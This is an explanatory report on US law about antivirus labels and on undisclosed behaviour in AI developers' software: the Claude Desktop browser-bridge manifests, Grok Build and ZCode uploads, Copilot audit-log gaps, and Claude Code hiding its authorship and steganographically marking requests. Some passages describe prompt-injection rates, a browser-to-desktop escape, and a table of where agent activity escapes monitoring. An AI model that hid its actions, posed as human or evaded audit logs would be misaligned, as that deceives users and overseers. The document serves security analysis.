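For companies that don't sell security products, the immunity remains strong. In March 2020 a California federal court dismissed a suit by Asurvio, which made software for updating drivers and had also objected to a Malwarebytes label. Asurvio said it competed with Malwarebytes because it offered some anti-malware help through live technical support and because both companies helped people's computers run better. The judge rejected both arguments, as Goldman describes in *Section 230 Protects Classifying Non-Competitive Software as a Threat*. The judge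 thought the second would let almost any maker of performance software get around the immunity by claiming to be a competitor.

An AI developer with no security product would probably be in the same position as Asurvio. A developer that sold a malware detection tool would have a better claim to be a rival. Microsoft is more exposed to this argument than a specialist security firm, because it competes with many of the companies whose software it judges.

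The immunity also has limits unrelated to competition. It protects the supply of blocking tools. A blog post accusing a company of hiding software doesn't block anything, so an antivirus firm would probably have to defend the post on other grounds, such as truth. Section 230 is also an American statute, so a European firm cannot count on it in its home courts.

### "Malicious", "threat" and "potentially unwanted"

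Even without immunity, Malwarebytes would lose only if Enigma showed that Malwarebytes had broken a law. Enigma's main claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false or misleading statements of fact but not opinions. The trial court dismissed the case again because it considered all of Malwarebytes' labels opinions.

The appeals court disagreed about two of them. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact when a security company applies them to a competitor's software. The majority thought that a reasonable person would take these words to mean malware, and that whether a program is malware can largely be tested factually. But the court found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim.

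Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He thought all three labels were opinions, because software has a range of features and no fixed point at which it becomes a threat. He counted at least 20 definitions of "threat" in a glossary that Enigma had cited from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also warned that a company might now face liability whenever a court disagreed with its definition of malware.

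His warning matters most for software from lawful companies. The majority used dictionary definitions to conclude that "malware" implies someone wrote the program to gain unauthorised access for "some nefarious purpose". Security firms often look at effects instead. F-Secure, for example, thought XCP could count as malware despite its lawful purpose. A security firm could therefore apply its own criteria correctly and still lose to a maker that proved it had no bad intent.

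The way a firm presents an otherwise safe label can also create legal risk. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes detected its programs through a "Threat Scan", described in the product as searching the places where malware hides, and that the default setting treated potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) as malware. Customers wrote to Enigma to ask why its software was an "infection". The word "potentially" gives a firm less protection if the user also sees a message that the computer is infected.

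### Labels beside an upgrade button

The Lanham Act only applies to commercial advertising or promotion. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes' warning labels appeared in a free trial designed to sell the full security product, next to a button marked "Upgrade Now". In its June 2024 order, the Northern District of California held that labels in this setting could count as advertising for Malwarebytes, and it refused to dismiss the case for lack of advertising or promotion.

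The order distinguishes an earlier case, *New.Net v. Lavasoft* (2004), in which a court compared a free detection program to a magazine that evaluates consumer goods. That program's labels were not commercial speech, partly because they appeared after the user's transaction with Lavasoft had ended. Malwarebytes also argued that nobody should have been misled, because it had published its definitions of "threat" and "malicious". The court thought it too early to decide how well those explanations worked, given that Enigma said hundreds of its customers had complained.

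Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, called it an edge case and thought the reasoning might apply only to the free version with its invitation to upgrade. Goldman was much more critical in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*. He pointed out that the same label appears in the free and the paid product. It would be strange for the label to be advertising before the customer paid and something else afterwards. He predicted that most security firms would never again flag another security firm's product, even one that deserved it.

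That prediction may be too pessimistic. In January 2019, Malwarebytes' *A user's right to choose* reported that several software makers had sued the company over PUP labels and that it had kept flagging their software. But Malwarebytes had not yet lost the immunity from Enigma's claims that a trial court granted it in 2017. A smaller firm might also be less willing to fight such lawsuits.

Moving the upgrade button would not remove all the risk. Enigma also has claims under New York law for deceptive business practices and for interfering with its customer relations. The interference claim covers automatic blocking and quarantine as well as labels, including the PUP label, so a label too vague for a false-advertising claim can still be part of a lawsuit.

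None of these rulings decided whether Malwarebytes' labels were false, because at this stage the courts had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true. By June 2024 the case had lasted more than seven years without a trial. A later Ninth Circuit decision could make such cases even more expensive. According to the EFF, the panel in *California v. Meta* held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial court denies it immunity under section 230. That case involved a social-media company, but a security firm denied immunity would presumably also have to keep defending the suit before it could appeal.

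### What the DMCA exemption covers now

To label a program accurately, a firm must first find out what the program does. This can be a legal problem if the analyst has to bypass a technical lock, because the DMCA still prohibits circumventing access controls on copyrighted works. The current temporary exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress adopted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024), are much broader than the 2006 exemption for music CDs. They include good-faith security research on computer programs, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Offices Ninth Triennial Section 1201*.

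This exemption has broadened over time. According to Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015), the first version covered only lawfully acquired devices and applied only if the research broke no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. In 2021 the Copyright Office dropped the condition about other laws, although researchers can still face claims under them, and clarified that security research can include research into privacy. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) told developers they could be more confident about examining other people's code, even when its makers had deliberately made it hard to read.

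An analyst at a security firm therefore has a much better defence today than Halderman and Felten had in 2005. But this exemption, like the 2006 one, leaves the ban on trafficking in place. A firm can take apart a protected program to see whether it hides files, but it still takes a legal risk if its product has to break an access control to remove the program. Another exemption lets people break the locks on phones, tablets, smart TVs and voice assistants to remove applications, but it doesn't lift the trafficking ban either.

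Research on AI systems has only partial protection. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to add an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Such research might test whether a model gives biased answers, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) has a chapter on the proposal. The Register of Copyrights considered the research important but thought that researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

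The refusal did not affect ordinary security research on programs that AI developers install on people's computers. A researcher can use the general exemption to check whether such a program has a security hole, but may have no exemption for getting past a technical lock to study the model's behaviour for other reasons. This could change at the next review of the exemptions, due in 2027.

### Which labels are safer?

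For a security firm in the United States, "potentially unwanted" is the safest of the usual labels, and "malicious" and "malware" are among the riskiest. "Trojan" is probably risky too, because it suggests that the maker set out to trick people. It is harder to predict how a court would treat "security risk", which Symantec used for XCP in 2005. A firm could argue that a risk is only a possibility, but the majority rejected Judge Bumatay's similar argument about "threat".

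"Potentially unwanted" is the legally safest label, but also one of the least informative. A firm may apply it to a program because it shows too many advertisements or because it hides from security products. A customer who sees only the label can't tell which the firm found, and may dismiss a serious warning as a minor complaint. The 2023 ruling gives firms a reason to keep using the label, especially when the program's maker is a rival with money for lawyers.

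A specific description, such as "This program hides files and has no uninstaller", is plainly a statement of fact, so the maker could sue if it were wrong. But the antivirus firm can check it by testing the program, and doesn't have to prove anything about the maker's intentions. If the test results are sound, the description may be easier to defend than "malicious", and it tells the customer much more than "potentially unwanted".

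## What did Claude Desktop install, and how did security firms judge it?

The closest parallel to XCP so far in an AI developer's software is a small configuration file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, installed it with its Mac app, Claude Desktop. Alexander Hanff, a privacy and security researcher, found the file in April 2026 while debugging his own program. It was in a folder belonging to Brave, a browser from a different company. Hanff had installed Claude Desktop earlier but had never installed any of Anthropic's browser extensions, and nobody had asked him whether the app could add anything to Brave.

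He published his findings on 18 April in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*. Others soon confirmed that the file existed, but disagreed about how dangerous it was and whether it was fair to call it "spyware".

### What Hanff found

Hanff repeated the search on a second Mac and found the same file in the folders of seven browsers: Chrome, Edge, Brave, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and Chromium. All seven use Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome. Five of them were not installed on the computer, and Claude Desktop had created folders for them. Hanff counted four missing browsers, but his own list of installed apps includes only Chrome and Brave from the seven.

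The oldest file, for Chrome, dated from 20 December 2025. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) had announced that users could now start a task in Claude Desktop and let it work in the browser. The timing suggests that the file had the ordinary purpose of making this feature work, but Anthropic did not mention the file to users. The other six files all appeared in the same second on 19 January 2026.

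All seven files had last changed on 16 April, months after Claude Desktop created them. The app's log listed 31 completed installations. Hanff concluded that Claude Desktop rewrites the files every time it starts, so a file the user deletes will return at the next launch. The log fits this explanation well, although the entries he published don't show what triggered each installation.

### How native messaging works

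A browser extension is a small program that runs inside the browser. The browser confines it to a sandbox, so it can't start other programs or freely read files on the disk. Some extensions have a good reason to get past this limit, such as a password manager's extension that may need to fetch a password from an app on the same computer. Native messaging is the standard way to do this in Chromium-based browsers.

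The app's maker puts a short text file, called a manifest, in a folder that the browser checks. The manifest gives the location of a program on the computer and lists the extensions that may start it, each identified by a 32-letter ID. When an extension tries to start the program, the browser reads the manifest. If the extension's ID is listed, the browser starts the program and passes messages between it and the extension. The program runs outside the sandbox with the user's own permissions, so it can do much more on the computer than the extension could.

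Anthropic's manifest pointed to a helper program inside Claude Desktop and listed three extension IDs. One belongs to the Claude extension in Chrome's web store, and Hanff did not identify the other two. If a user has a listed extension and it connects, Claude Desktop can use the helper to control the browser through the extension. Hanff called this connection a bridge.

Without a listed extension, the browser never starts the helper. Hanff acknowledged that at rest, "the bridge does nothing." The file had no effect on his own Mac, where he had never installed the extension.

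Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has a similar bridge. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes its own manifest the first time the user enables the Chrome integration. The company therefore already had a product that set up browser control only when the user asked for it, and Claude Desktop could presumably have done the same.

### What others confirmed

Within days, people on Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn were reporting the same files, as Malwarebytes researcher Pieter Arntz noted on 22 April in *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026). Noah M. Kenney, a security researcher at Digital 520, confirmed the discovery in an email to The Register, according to eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026).

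*Claude in Chrome MCP Troubleshooting*, a guide by the American security firm Trail of Bits, provides further confirmation. It describes the manifest as a nuisance for people who use both Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Claude Code. Each product registers a helper for the same extension. If the browser starts the wrong one, the user gets an error message that the extension is not connected, even though everything seems to be running. Trail of Bits tells Claude Code users to rename Claude Desktop's manifest so that Chrome ignores it. If Hanff is right that Claude Desktop rewrites the manifest, this works only until the user next opens Claude Desktop.

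The guide covers only Chrome's folder on Macs, so it does not confirm the files for the six other browsers. Most of the other reports also covered only Macs, and Malwarebytes wrote that it was "in the dark" about Windows and Linux.

Malwarebytes seems to have relied on Hanff's account and the users' reports, since Arntz described no test of his own. Arntz also wrote that Hanff had tested on "a clean machine", but the files on Hanff's second Mac went back to December, so Hanff had not set it up specially for the test. Several people reproduced the finding, so this doesn't cast doubt on it.

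Nobody reported that the bridge had collected anyone's data. Hanff described his security concerns as threat scenarios and did not claim that anyone was exploiting them. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude Desktop Secretly Installs Browser Backdoor on macOS* (2026), went further, explaining its classification on the grounds that using Claude Desktop "leads to unauthorized access and control over user browsers". The entry is poor evidence that any such access took place, because software generated its summary and the OECD warns that the database does not represent its official views.

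### What could the bridge do?

Hanff took his description of the bridge's abilities from Anthropic's documentation. Claude can open tabs, read pages, fill in forms and record what happens in the browser. It also "shares your browser's login state", so it can use any website where the user is already signed in. Hanff wrote that if he had his bank open in a tab, the bridge could read the page as him.

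Hanff quoted documentation for Claude Code, although he had warned his readers not to confuse it with Claude Desktop. The two products can probably do similar things, because both work through the same extension. But Malwarebytes pointed out that Anthropic had published no detailed description of Claude Desktop's bridge, so outsiders did not know exactly what data passed through it. The same mix-up weakens Hanff's complaint that Anthropic installed the manifest in browsers it publicly said it did not support, because that statement was also about Claude Code.

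His main security argument was that the manifest would save an attacker a step. An attacker who took over one of the three listed extensions, perhaps by hijacking the account Anthropic uses to publish updates, could use it to start the helper immediately on any computer that already had the manifest. Otherwise, the attacker would first have to get a manifest onto the disk.

Hanff thought this extra step would either alert the user or require additional privileges. But Claude Desktop had written seven manifests without doing either, so any ordinary program on the Mac could probably do the same. The step mainly hinders attackers who are still confined to the browser's sandbox. An attacker who controls only an extension is confined in this way, so Hanff's argument holds for the case he had in mind.

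The benefit to an attacker of starting the helper is less clear. Hanff wrote that it would mean running code outside the sandbox, but the manifest only lets an extension start one particular program and send it messages. Whether those messages could make the program open files or run commands depends on how Anthropic wrote it. Hanff checked who had signed the helper and when, but did not report analyzing the commands it accepts. If the helper only relays instructions to the browser, an attacker who hijacked an extension might gain little from starting it, because the extension can already read and click on the pages the user visits.

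This uncertainty also affects the harshest assessment by a security firm, Antiy's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026). Antiy, a Chinese company, wrote that the design met all the preconditions for a remote attack, which it called feasible in theory. It described how such an attack might proceed but did not demonstrate one.

Antiy also considered fake extensions. An attacker can't publish an extension with one of Anthropic's IDs in the official store, but might persuade someone to install one from elsewhere. The manifest would then let the fake extension start the helper. This is a weakness, but an attacker who can get a user to install malicious software by hand has many other options.

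### Old numbers and newer attacks

Much of the alarm concerned prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI in material it will read, such as a web page. If Claude follows the hidden instructions, the attacker can use its access to the browser. Hanff cited Anthropic's launch announcement for the Chrome extension, which reported that attacks worked 23.6 percent of the time without defences and 11.2 percent with them.

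He then wrote that prompt injection could compromise the feature on people's laptops roughly one time in four. That is the rate for the browser extension without defences, and the rate for the extension as Anthropic had released it was about one in nine. Claude Desktop did not install the extension, so a user who had only the manifest had no Claude in the browser to attack.

The figures were out of date by then as well. Anthropic launched the extension in August 2025. By the end of November it had changed the default model twice and let users choose among three newer ones, according to its release notes. The August rates are therefore weak evidence of how easily anyone could have attacked the extension in April 2026. Antiy still used the 11.2 percent figure in June as if it were current.

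More recent reports don't give a comparable rate, but they show that the connection between browser and computer remained a problem. In July, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* that six lines of JavaScript could push Claude's Chrome extension into tasks involving Gmail and calendars. The researchers had alerted Anthropic several times.

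In November, the security researcher Gal Weizman described in *ThisBash Escape* how any browser extension that could control the claude.ai website could make Claude Desktop run code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. The attack used Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Claude Desktop from a phone or browser, which Anthropic is now retiring. It did not use the manifest that Hanff had found, but it confirmed his broader worry that an attacker might get from the browser to the rest of the computer through Claude Desktop.

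### Undisclosed, but not cloaked

Anthropic did not tell users about the manifests, and most people would never have found them. The manifests are inside the user's Library folder, which macOS has hidden from its file browser by default since 2011. Hanff also found no list of registered helper programs in the settings of macOS, the browsers or Claude Desktop. Searching for the files required a terminal command and some idea of what to look for.

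Claude Desktop did nothing to interfere with such a search, however. The filenames included Anthropic's and Claude's names, and an ordinary command listed all the files. The app's log recorded each installation with the browser's name and the file's full location. macOS had also tagged the files with the app that wrote them, and the tag matched the one on Claude Desktop's log. Claude Desktop's behaviour was undisclosed, but it did not hide its files the way XCP did, by removing them from the lists that Windows gave to other programs.

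Like any program, the helper appears in the list of processes only while it is running. Trail of Bits tells its readers to use a command-line search to see which of the two helpers is active. This contradicts two reports. Hanff wrote that programs started through native messaging do not appear in the standard macOS tools for viewing processes, and Antiy wrote that users could not find the helper with an activity monitor or a command-line search.

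Hanff also objected to the manifest's name, "com.anthropic.claude_browser_extension", because it sounded harmless, and preferred something like "browser_agent_bridge". His name is more informative, but Anthropic's is accurate enough, since the file is there to connect Claude's browser extension. Anthropic's name also identifies the company, which a company trying to disguise the file would be unlikely to do.

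The returning files are a better reason for complaint. A user who deletes a manifest has clearly decided against having it, and Claude Desktop puts it back without asking. eWeek advised people who wanted to stop this to uninstall the app and use Claude's website instead. Uninstalling should make any leftover manifest harmless, because the helper program is inside the app and is removed with it. Zoom's web server was more troublesome in this respect, because it stayed on Macs after users deleted the app and could still reinstall it.

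### Was it spyware?

Hanff called the bridge "pre-installed spyware capability". He argued that Claude Desktop had already set up everything except the extension, and that the user might later get the extension without understanding what it would activate. An employer could install it on a work computer, for instance, or Anthropic could include it in an update.

Malwarebytes thought the word was unfair, because native messaging is a standard technique and the bridge needs a matching extension. Kenney also rejected the word, even though he had confirmed the facts. Darrow, a company that helps lawyers and insurers assess legal risks, defended Anthropic most strongly. It said that installing the manifest in advance, as a builder does with plumbing, lets the extension work without a second installation step, and that password managers, meeting assistants and developer tools often do the same.

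The critics of the word "spyware" have the better case. It normally means software that gathers information about people, and nobody showed that the dormant bridge gathered any. Hanff could cite the Anti-Spyware Coalition's broader definition, based on consent and control, which the manifest arguably fits. But that definition covered spyware "and other potentially unwanted technologies", so a program could meet it without being spyware.

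Darrow's comparison has a weakness too. Convenience may explain why Anthropic prepared Chrome for an extension that many of its users would want, but not why Claude Desktop created folders for five browsers that were not on the computer, or why it made all these changes without telling anyone. Even Darrow, Anthropic's strongest defender, advised companies that install such components to disclose them and explain what they do and how to turn them off.

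### The claim under EU law

Hanff also accused Anthropic of breaking Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind website cookie notices. It requires informed consent for storing information on a person's device or reading what is already there, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. Hanff argued that the manifests weren't necessary for anything he had requested, because he had never installed the extension they were for.

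In Hanff's reading, Anthropic broke the law as soon as Claude Desktop wrote the files, even though the bridge was dormant. Darrow's main legal argument is that a viable privacy claim needs evidence that a company actually collected data and that harm followed. That requirement would be a serious problem for someone seeking compensation, but it does not address Hanff's claim, which is about storing the files.

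Anthropic could argue that browser control is part of the service people request when they install Claude Desktop. That argument is plausible for someone who uses the feature in Chrome, but much harder to make for Hanff, who had deliberately avoided the extension, and harder still for a browser that isn't on the computer. Hanff's claim is therefore stronger than his use of the word "spyware", but it is still only a complainant's interpretation, and he cited no ruling about a similar file.

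A few days after his first post, Hanff sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist letter, which he published in That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*. He threatened to file civil and criminal complaints unless the company released an update within 72 hours that removed the manifests and did not restore them until the user installed the extension. He also added a claim under Article 337C of Malta's Criminal Code, which he said makes it a crime to install or alter software or data without authorisation.

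He also extended his demand to Claude Code, which his first post had expressly excluded. This part of the letter is weaker because, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes its manifest when the user enables the Chrome integration, and a user who does that has at least asked for browser control.

### The security firms' verdicts

Malwarebytes rejected the label "spyware" but still criticised Anthropic. Arntz thought the company had probably wanted Claude's browser features to work across all Chromium-based browsers, but wrote that this "doesn't excuse doing it silently". He also criticised it for enlarging the computer's attack surface, the number of places where an attacker could try to get in. He thought Anthropic should at least have told users about the change so they could weigh the benefits against the risks.

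Antiy published its assessment in mid-June and called the behaviour "highly dangerous". That phrase comes from an AI translation of the Chinese report and may not match the original tone exactly, but the rest of the report is similarly severe. Antiy gave its highest risk rating to browser automation, the use of existing logins and automatic form filling. It also objected that Anthropic had changed the configuration of other companies' browsers without those companies' knowledge. It thought Anthropic had done so to spare users permission requests.

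Antiy's report draws heavily on Hanff's and contains at least one technical mistake. Antiy describes the manifest as signed with an official certificate, which would help it pass as legitimate. The manifest is a plain text file, and Hanff found the signature on the helper program.

The two firms agreed on nearly all the facts and disagreed mostly about how to judge a dormant capability. Malwarebytes gave weight to the bridge's inactivity without an extension. Antiy judged the bridge by what it would allow once active, and treated the missing extension as a temporary condition. Antiy's approach makes sense for a company deciding which apps to allow on computers with confidential data, but Malwarebytes' verdict more accurately described what had happened to Hanff's Mac.

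Trail of Bits did not assess the manifest as a security risk at all. It wanted people's tools to work.

| Security firm | Description of the file | Main objection | Action by its products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | Not spyware | Silent installation and a larger attack surface | None announced |
| Antiy | Part of "highly dangerous" behaviour | Powerful access prepared without permission | None announced |
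| Trail of Bits | Source of a configuration conflict | Interferes with Claude Code | None; instructions for disabling the file by hand |

### Did any product detect the file?

None of these firms announced that its software would detect or remove the manifest, and neither Hanff nor eWeek mentioned a product that did. Malwarebytes published its verdict on its blog four days after Hanff's post, sooner than most antivirus firms had acted against XCP. But a Malwarebytes customer with the file on a Mac would not have learned about it from the product.

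The file would have been technically easy to detect. The seven manifests on Hanff's second Mac were identical and contained nothing specific to him or his computer, so a simple signature could probably have matched the file on any Mac with the same version of Claude Desktop. Antiy suggested that ordinary security products would have trouble detecting the software because it looked legitimate. That may explain why no product flagged it automatically, but it would not have stopped a firm from adding a signature once Hanff had published the file's name and contents.

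Removing the file would have been harder, because Claude Desktop would apparently have restored it at the next launch. A security product would have had to keep deleting the file or block the app from writing it, and either would have disabled browser control for people who wanted it. A notice that explained the file and let the user decide would have avoided this problem.

Malwarebytes' criteria for PUPs include installation without consent and difficult removal. Both arguably apply to the manifest, so the criteria might have supported a PUP label. But Hanff had chosen to install Claude Desktop, and the criteria leave room for judgement. Arntz did not discuss them in his post, so it is unclear whether Malwarebytes considered the label and rejected it.

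Security products do sometimes block AI developers' software. In June, a user on Google's developer forum reported in *[PSA] Malwarebytes is quarantining the Antigravity extension this morning* that Malwarebytes had disabled part of Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool. Another user wrote in *False Positive* that SentinelOne's behavioural detection had blocked Antigravity as ransomware. Both considered the alarms mistaken, and the second user blamed the way Antigravity ran commands and rapidly created files. Claude Desktop's manifest was a short text file that did nothing by itself, so behavioural detection had much less to react to.

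### Anthropic's response

Anthropic made no public comment in the first days. Malwarebytes could not find a statement and asked the company for one. Arntz promised to add any reply to his post, but the post contains none. eWeek also reported on 27 April that Anthropic had said nothing publicly. In the post that introduced his cease-and-desist letter, Hanff wrote that the company had not answered his correspondence either.

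Antiy reported in June that Anthropic had since changed the app. In the same report, Antiy first called the change an "authorization switch" and later a pop-up requesting permission. With a pop-up, users decide before the app acts, but a switch may be on by default and go unnoticed. Antiy gave no source and did not say which version of Claude Desktop introduced the change.

Anthropic's release notes offer little support for this claim. Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026) lists no such change between 28 April and 12 May, but it covers only the Claude Code part of the app. Anthropic's (2026) broader notes for versions released from 5 to 23 June don't mention the manifest or a new permission request either. The 9 June entry does list a fix for one of the app's menus, where the switches for connectors, plugins and the Chrome extension did not respond to direct clicks.

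Claude Desktop therefore had a switch for the Chrome extension by early June, and this may be what Antiy meant. But it is unclear from the entry when Anthropic added the switch, or whether turning it off stops the app from writing manifests. Anthropic could also have made a change that it left out of its notes. Someone could settle the question by installing a current version on a Mac that has never had Claude Desktop and checking the browsers' folders before and after the first launch.

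It is also unclear whether Hanff carried out his threat. The summaries of his posts about Claude, alongside That Privacy Guy's *Using Claude to reclaim privacy by replacing mobile apps*, mention the 72-hour deadline but don't mention a filed complaint or a fix. He had told Anthropic in his letter that he used its services every day, and he later used Claude Code to build private replacements for the apps on his phone.

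## What can an AI agent hide, and what can security software detect?

Anyone who knew where to look could find the configuration file that Claude Desktop put in browsers' folders. Other activity by AI agents is harder to check because much of it never touches the user's disk. An agent's installed program exchanges messages with the developer's servers, where the AI model usually runs. The developer gives the model written instructions that users don't normally see, and the model then chooses its own actions. Activity can go unnoticed in the program, the messages, the instructions or the model's choices, and security software on the user's computer can examine only the program well.

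| Where activity can be hidden | What security software on the computer can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| The installed program | Files, processes, network connections and the size of uploads | Whether the user agreed; the contents of data the program has locked |
| The developer's servers | Which servers the program contacts, and how often | What the servers store or log, and what settings they will send next |
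| The developer's instructions to the model | Instructions stored in the program; commands the agent runs | Instructions added on the server; the reason for a command |
| The model's own choices | Commands, opened files and connections on that computer | The model's purpose; what happens on other people's systems |

### Inside the installed program

In May 2026 Alexander Hanff, who had found Claude Desktop's file a month earlier, reported that Google's Chrome browser was downloading an AI model of about 4 gigabytes without asking users. The model, Gemini Nano, runs on the user's computer. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed that the file exists, and its reporter found it in Chrome's folder on a Mac. According to 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), the download seemed to depend on whether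 certain Gemini features were enabled. That Privacy Guy reported that Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, replied that users could opt out. The option is little help to people who don't know about the download.

A security product could easily detect a file of that size and determine that Chrome had written it. But the file looks the same whether the computer's user wanted Google's AI features or had never heard of them. To tell these cases apart, the product would need information about what Chrome had disclosed to each user.

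Grok Build, a programming agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, uploaded much more sensitive data. In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as cereblab put a marked file in a project, told the agent not to open it and recorded the program's network traffic. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the recording contained the file word for word, along with the project's entire change history. The model had not read the file, but the program had uploaded the whole project through a separate connection. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes cereblab as saying that the upload was "independent of what the agent reads".

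In one test on a 12-gigabyte project, the exchange with the model was about 192 kilobytes, while the separate connection carried 5.1 gigabytes. Any agent whose model runs on a remote server has to send some of the user's code there, but cereblab found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no such package. The project's history can contain passwords that a programmer deleted long ago. The tests did not show that xAI trained a model on the code or that its staff read any of it.

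Turning off the setting "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads, because it controlled only whether xAI could use the data for training. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), xAI said it had respected users' choice when they disabled data upload. This can be true if xAI meant a separate privacy command in the program, but many users would have tried the more obvious setting first. xAI did not explain why it had collected whole projects. Musk promised that the company would delete everything it had received, but according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it was unclear how customers could verify this.

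Two months later, a technology blogger called ferstar noticed that ZCode, a programming agent from the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, was taking up an unusual amount of disk space because of an encrypted package of about 313 megabytes. A readable list next to the package showed that it covered some 42,000 files, most of them from the project's history. According to Huxiu's *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), ZCode uploaded such packages to Alibaba's cloud whenever a user was logged in, and two switches in its settings did not prevent this. Zhipu apologised and blamed a feature that was on by default. It said it destroyed the data after use, and promised to publish the source code and bring in outside reviewers.

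A security product could have detected both uploads as network connections and measured them. A rule against programming tools that send gigabytes in the background might have caught Grok Build. But to read what a program sends, a product usually has to decrypt the traffic. Some companies do this on their own computers with a special certificate, much as Superfish did for advertising. Even then, a product could have recorded only the size and destination of ZCode's upload, because ZCode encrypted the package before sending it and only Zhipu had the key.

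Neither program hid its files or connections from ordinary tools, so this was mostly undisclosed behaviour rather than concealment. ZCode came closer to concealment, because users could not open an encrypted package made from their work. But encryption also protects data from thieves, so it doesn't prove that Zhipu wanted to hide anything from users.

### On the developer's servers

On 13 July, Grok Build stopped uploading projects from cereblab's computer because xAI's server had started sending it a different setting. The program itself had not changed. Another developer, Peter Dedene, saw the same change on his account. A later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could turn the feature back on without an update. xAI then published Grok Build's source code, which lets outsiders check what the program can do, but not which settings the server will send in the future.

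This is a problem for any security firm that judges a program by its code. A signature would have matched Grok Build both before and after the switch, although the program behaved very differently. A firm that flagged it on 12 July would have been right, but the alert might have been out of date a day later. More worryingly, a program that passes a test today can start uploading files next week.

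A server can also fail to record what an agent does. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works with a company's documents in Microsoft's cloud, where administrators rely on an audit log to see who opened which file. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the usual log entry. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he wrote that users could cause this deliberately with a simple request, but that it also happened by chance. A dishonest employee could therefore have read confidential files without the log showing it, and a company's log might have gaps even if nobody had tried to cause them.

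Microsoft planned a full fix for 17 August and told Korman it did not intend to inform customers. It explained that it assigns a public reference number to a flaw only when customers have to do something, and this fix would reach them automatically. That reasoning makes sense for the repair, but not for the old logs, which a company might need in an investigation or a lawsuit. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* calls the flaw critical, but Microsoft rated it "important", one step lower. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

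Nothing suggests that Microsoft wanted the gaps in its log. But Copilot opened the file in the cloud, so the customer depended on that log. Antivirus software on an employee's PC could not have filled the gaps, because it would have detected only an ordinary connection to Microsoft.

### In the instructions to the model

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code from Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, developers found a feature that removed Anthropic's internal names and the words "Claude Code" when the tool contributed to public software projects. The contributions would look as if a person had written them. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, said that users could force the feature on but not off. He thought it reasonable to hide internal codenames, but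 considered it another matter for the AI to "actively pretend to be human".

Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment. It may have meant the feature to protect the names of unreleased models, which would mainly concern its own programmers. That purpose doesn't explain why the feature also removed the name of a product that was already public.

Security software can detect an agent saving a change and sending it to a public project. It can't determine from the missing credit that the developer told the agent to leave it out, because most human programmers don't credit an AI either. An analyst can sometimes find the instruction in the installed program, but not if the developer adds it on the server. The feature didn't harm the user's computer. It misled the people who received the code, who were not the security firm's customers.

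A second feature discovered in Claude Code was closer to XCP, because Anthropic had taken steps to keep people from noticing it. Claude Code sends the model a line with the current date. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) showed that the program could change the punctuation of that line to carry a hidden message. Hiding information inside something that looks ordinary is called steganography.

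The program first checked whether the user had replaced Anthropic's server address with another one, such as a company's internal gateway or a reseller. If not, it left the line unchanged. Otherwise, it checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, whether the address was on a list of mostly Chinese companies and resellers, and whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI developer, such as DeepSeek or Zhipu. The first result determined whether the date had dashes or slashes, and the other two determined which of four nearly identical apostrophes the program used. The line could therefore carry eight combinations of results. Anthropic had also scrambled the lists of addresses and names so that they did not appear as readable text in the program.

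The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) traced the feature to a 2 April release, whose notes did not mention it. The headline is a little too broad because, by Thereallo's reading of the code, the feature would have marked someone in Paris who used a listed reseller but not someone in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic.

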